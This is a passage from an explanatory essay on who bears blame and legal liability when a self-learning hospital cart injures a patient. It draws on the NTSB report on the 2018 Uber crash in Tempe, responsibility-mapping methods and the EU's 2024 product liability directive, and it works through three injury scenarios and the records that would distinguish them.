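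For a simple hazard model, engineers can get part of the answer by replaying the cart's logged stops through its update rule. If the result differs from the value the cart stored, the software did not follow its rule, which is an ordinary fault. If the values match, engineers have to judge whether the rule was good enough.

Engineers can check other copies of the cart to help with that judgement. Suppose they run the same rule on logs from 200 other wards and measure the floors there. If the rule gives too high a value on 30 of those wards, the design is poor. If it does so on only one, the accident ward probably supplied unusual data.

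The boundary between design errors and learning errors is still partly a matter of judgement, because the designers also chose which data the rule would use. Counting every wrong value as a learning error would excuse careless design, but counting them all as design errors would require a rule that never produces a wrong value, which is impossible when the floor can change overnight.

Porter and colleagues add that users share a duty to provide good training data. A hospital that changes its floor polish without telling anyone may therefore have contributed to what the cart learned. But the hospital can fulfil this duty only if the manufacturer has explained that polish matters.

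### Who had which task in the Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a crash, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

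The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, had gone from two operators per car to one, and rarely checked the videos of operators at work. The NTSB determines causes but does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

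*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to demonstrate a method for mapping responsibility. Each entry in its diagrams has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Labelled arrows show which kind of responsibility is involved, who uses whose output and who is subordinate to whom.

Their first diagram shows the tasks before the crash. The driving software has to warn of a collision, and the operator, who uses the warning, has to intervene. Uber has to analyse the risks and monitor the operator, and the whole organisation has a moral duty to maintain a good safety culture.

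The second diagram uses guide words, as in a HAZOP study, to mark what went wrong. The warning was "late", while the risk analysis and the operator's monitoring were "insufficient". The diagram also relabels the arrows. The software's task becomes a causal contribution, because software cannot deserve blame. The operator's task becomes moral accountability, with criminal liability for endangerment, a charge to which she pleaded guilty.

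The diagram also shows how one person's failure makes another's task harder. Poor risk analysis contributed to poor software, which warned late and left the operator less time. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for a system that others designed.

The legal outcome partly supports this concern. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family, so no court tested its civil liability. Yet in a bow-tie diagram of the case, Ryan Conmy and colleagues found that Uber, rather than the operator, was responsible for most of the safety barriers. They caution that the number of barriers does not measure anyone's share in causing the crash. The operator also bore some blame, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its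 force.

The available records may make a liability sink more likely. A camera in the car and data from the operator's phone documented her behaviour almost to the second. But Ryan and colleagues could attribute decisions such as the switch to a single operator only to the company, because the public documents do not identify individuals.

None of the NTSB's findings concerns anything the car learned on the road, but the method also works for learning systems. Suppose a hospital technician must approve every increase in the cart's speed. Using the guide word "overloaded", the designers consider what happens if 20 requests arrive in one morning. "Insufficient" covers a technician who checks only the log, and "conflict" covers a manufacturer and a hospital that each expect the other to measure the floor. If the designers don't solve these problems, the technician could become the liability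 sink.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) closes, at least on paper, much of the liability gap that Burton and colleagues described. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still applies to older ones. Member states must write the new directive into national law by that date.

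The directive makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Software counts as a product no matter how the customer receives it.

Under EU law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 requires courts to consider all circumstances, explicitly including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The patient still has to show a defect, but the manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the cart learned the behaviour. A warning label is no defence either, because warnings cannot make an otherwise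 defective product safe.

Burton and colleagues point out that courts consider familiar dangers when they decide what the public can expect. Scalding from hot tea is a familiar danger, but people expect it when they knock over a cup, not when a cart stops next to them.

The manufacturer's control often continues after the sale. Under Article 4, a manufacturer keeps control if it can still supply software updates, or if it makes or authorises a change to the product. A company that maintains its carts through fleet updates will therefore usually stay in control of them for years. This affects its defences:

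| Defence | How it applies to a cart that the manufacturer can still update |
|---|---|
| The defect probably arose after the sale | Not available if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Available only if the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed it during the period of control |
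| The law required the feature that made the product defective | Available, but unlikely to help because no law requires the cart to store a wrong braking value |

The defence for undiscoverable defects matters most for hazards that nobody listed. A manufacturer that never thought of scalds cannot rely on its ignorance, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect. Reports of spills from other carts would count against it. However, Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude this defence and introduce new ones for particular kinds of product, so the result may differ between countries.

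An injured patient cannot easily prove what went wrong inside a learning system. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer does not disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. This includes a legal duty to equip the product for logging.
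- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, but the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require claimants to explain how the AI works.

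Several parties can each be liable for the whole damage, and a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A contract between the manufacturer and the hospital cannot take away the patient's claim. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. If continuous learning amounts to a substantial modification, the modified cart counts as newly supplied on the day of the change, which restarts the normal ten-year period for claims.

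The directive does not introduce the vicarious liability that Burton and colleagues wanted for users. National law still determines whether the hospital must pay for its own negligence.

### One injury with three explanations

Suppose a patient is standing 1.2 m ahead of the cart on a polished floor that allows a deceleration of only 0.4 m/s². The cart has stored a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² and is travelling at 1.0 m/s. It rolls 0.5 m before the brakes act and hits the patient at about 0.66 m/s, breaking her wrist. At 0.72 m/s, the correct speed for this floor, it would have stopped about 20 cm short of her. The cart went on sale in the European Union in 2027, and its manufacturer can still update it.

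**A poor update rule.** The designers let the cart raise its speed after three good stops anywhere on the ward, and the cart made all three in a dry doorway. The software did exactly what they had specified. The designers may deserve blame, along with any manager who overruled their concerns, because they could have foreseen that one doorway does not represent a whole floor. The responsibility gap that Matthias described hardly exists here, since people chose the rule and could have tested it. The manufacturer would very probably have to pay.

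In this case, the rule is sound but the data are misleading. The rule requires 50 good stops spread over the floor and a separate measurement by a technician. During two weeks of building work, non-slip mats cover the polished floor. The cart makes its 50 stops on the mats, and the technician correctly measures 1.0 m/s². A contractor then removes the mats overnight, and the accident happens the next morning.

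Every measurement was correct when the cart or the technician made it, so perhaps nobody deserves blame. If the manual told the hospital to report changes to the floor, the hospital's building department may deserve some blame. This version comes closest to Matthias's gap, but mainly for blame. The patient's lawyers could argue that a cart that learns about floors must also notice when a floor changes, for example by braking briefly at the start of each corridor. The contractor's part in the accident would not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer would probably have to pay, but it has a better chance in this version of showing that the cart was not defective.

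The rule is the same, but a faulty sensor reports a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² for every stop on the polished floor. The software prompts the technician to make the separate measurement. The technician ticks the box without making it, and the hospital approves the higher speed.

The technician failed at an assigned task, but how much blame he deserves depends on his training, his workload and what the screen showed him. His managers may deserve more blame if they gave him 20 approvals to finish before lunch. The designers may share the blame for accepting a tick where they could have required a number. The manufacturer is liable for the defective sensor, and the technician's omission does not reduce what it owes the patient. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, and the patient may also be able to sue the hospital for negligence.

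The result could change if the hospital had installed other software to remove the speed limit. The manufacturer would not have authorised that change, so the hospital might itself count as a manufacturer. It is less clear whether a hospital that simply keeps using its own modified cart legally "puts it into service".

### The records that distinguish them

In all three versions, the cart's final record looks the same: a stored deceleration of 1.0 m/s², a speed of 1.0 m/s and a collision. Investigators need the history behind the stored value:

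| Evidence | Poor rule | Removed mats | Skipped measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the logged stops | Accepts 1.0 m/s² after three stops in one place | Proposes 1.0 m/s² after 50 stops across the floor | Proposes 1.0 m/s² after 50 stops across the floor |
| Same rule tested on other wards | Often too high | Rarely too high | Rarely too high |
| Sensor test after the accident | Normal | Normal | Faulty |
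| Hospital's floor records | No change | Mats removed the night before | No change |
| Approval record | None required | Measured value with time and place | A tick and no value |

The replay alone cannot show whether the mats were removed or the measurement was skipped, because the log in either case contains 50 apparently good stops. The cart also cannot supply the hospital's floor records. The manufacturer and the hospital therefore have to agree before the cart arrives on which records each will keep.

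To assess blame, investigators also need records about people: the designers' reasons for accepting three stops, any objections from colleagues, the technician's training and the number of requests he handled that day. Without these, they could document a missing measurement much more easily than a bad management decision, as in Tempe.

Investigators may also need the records long after the cart has stopped using them. A braking estimate may use only the last 50 stops, but an injured person normally has three years to start proceedings after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. If the cart overwrites its records of old stops, the evidence could disappear within days. Whenever it changes its hazard model, the cart should therefore copy the stop records, the version of the update rule and the old value to separate storage.

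The directive encourages manufacturers to disclose such records but does not require them to create any. If another law requires logging and the cart cannot keep logs, the court presumes a defect. If no law requires it, the manufacturer may have nothing to disclose. The patient might still receive compensation under the easier standard of proof for complex products, but nobody would learn whether to correct the rule, the sensor or the hospital's approval process.
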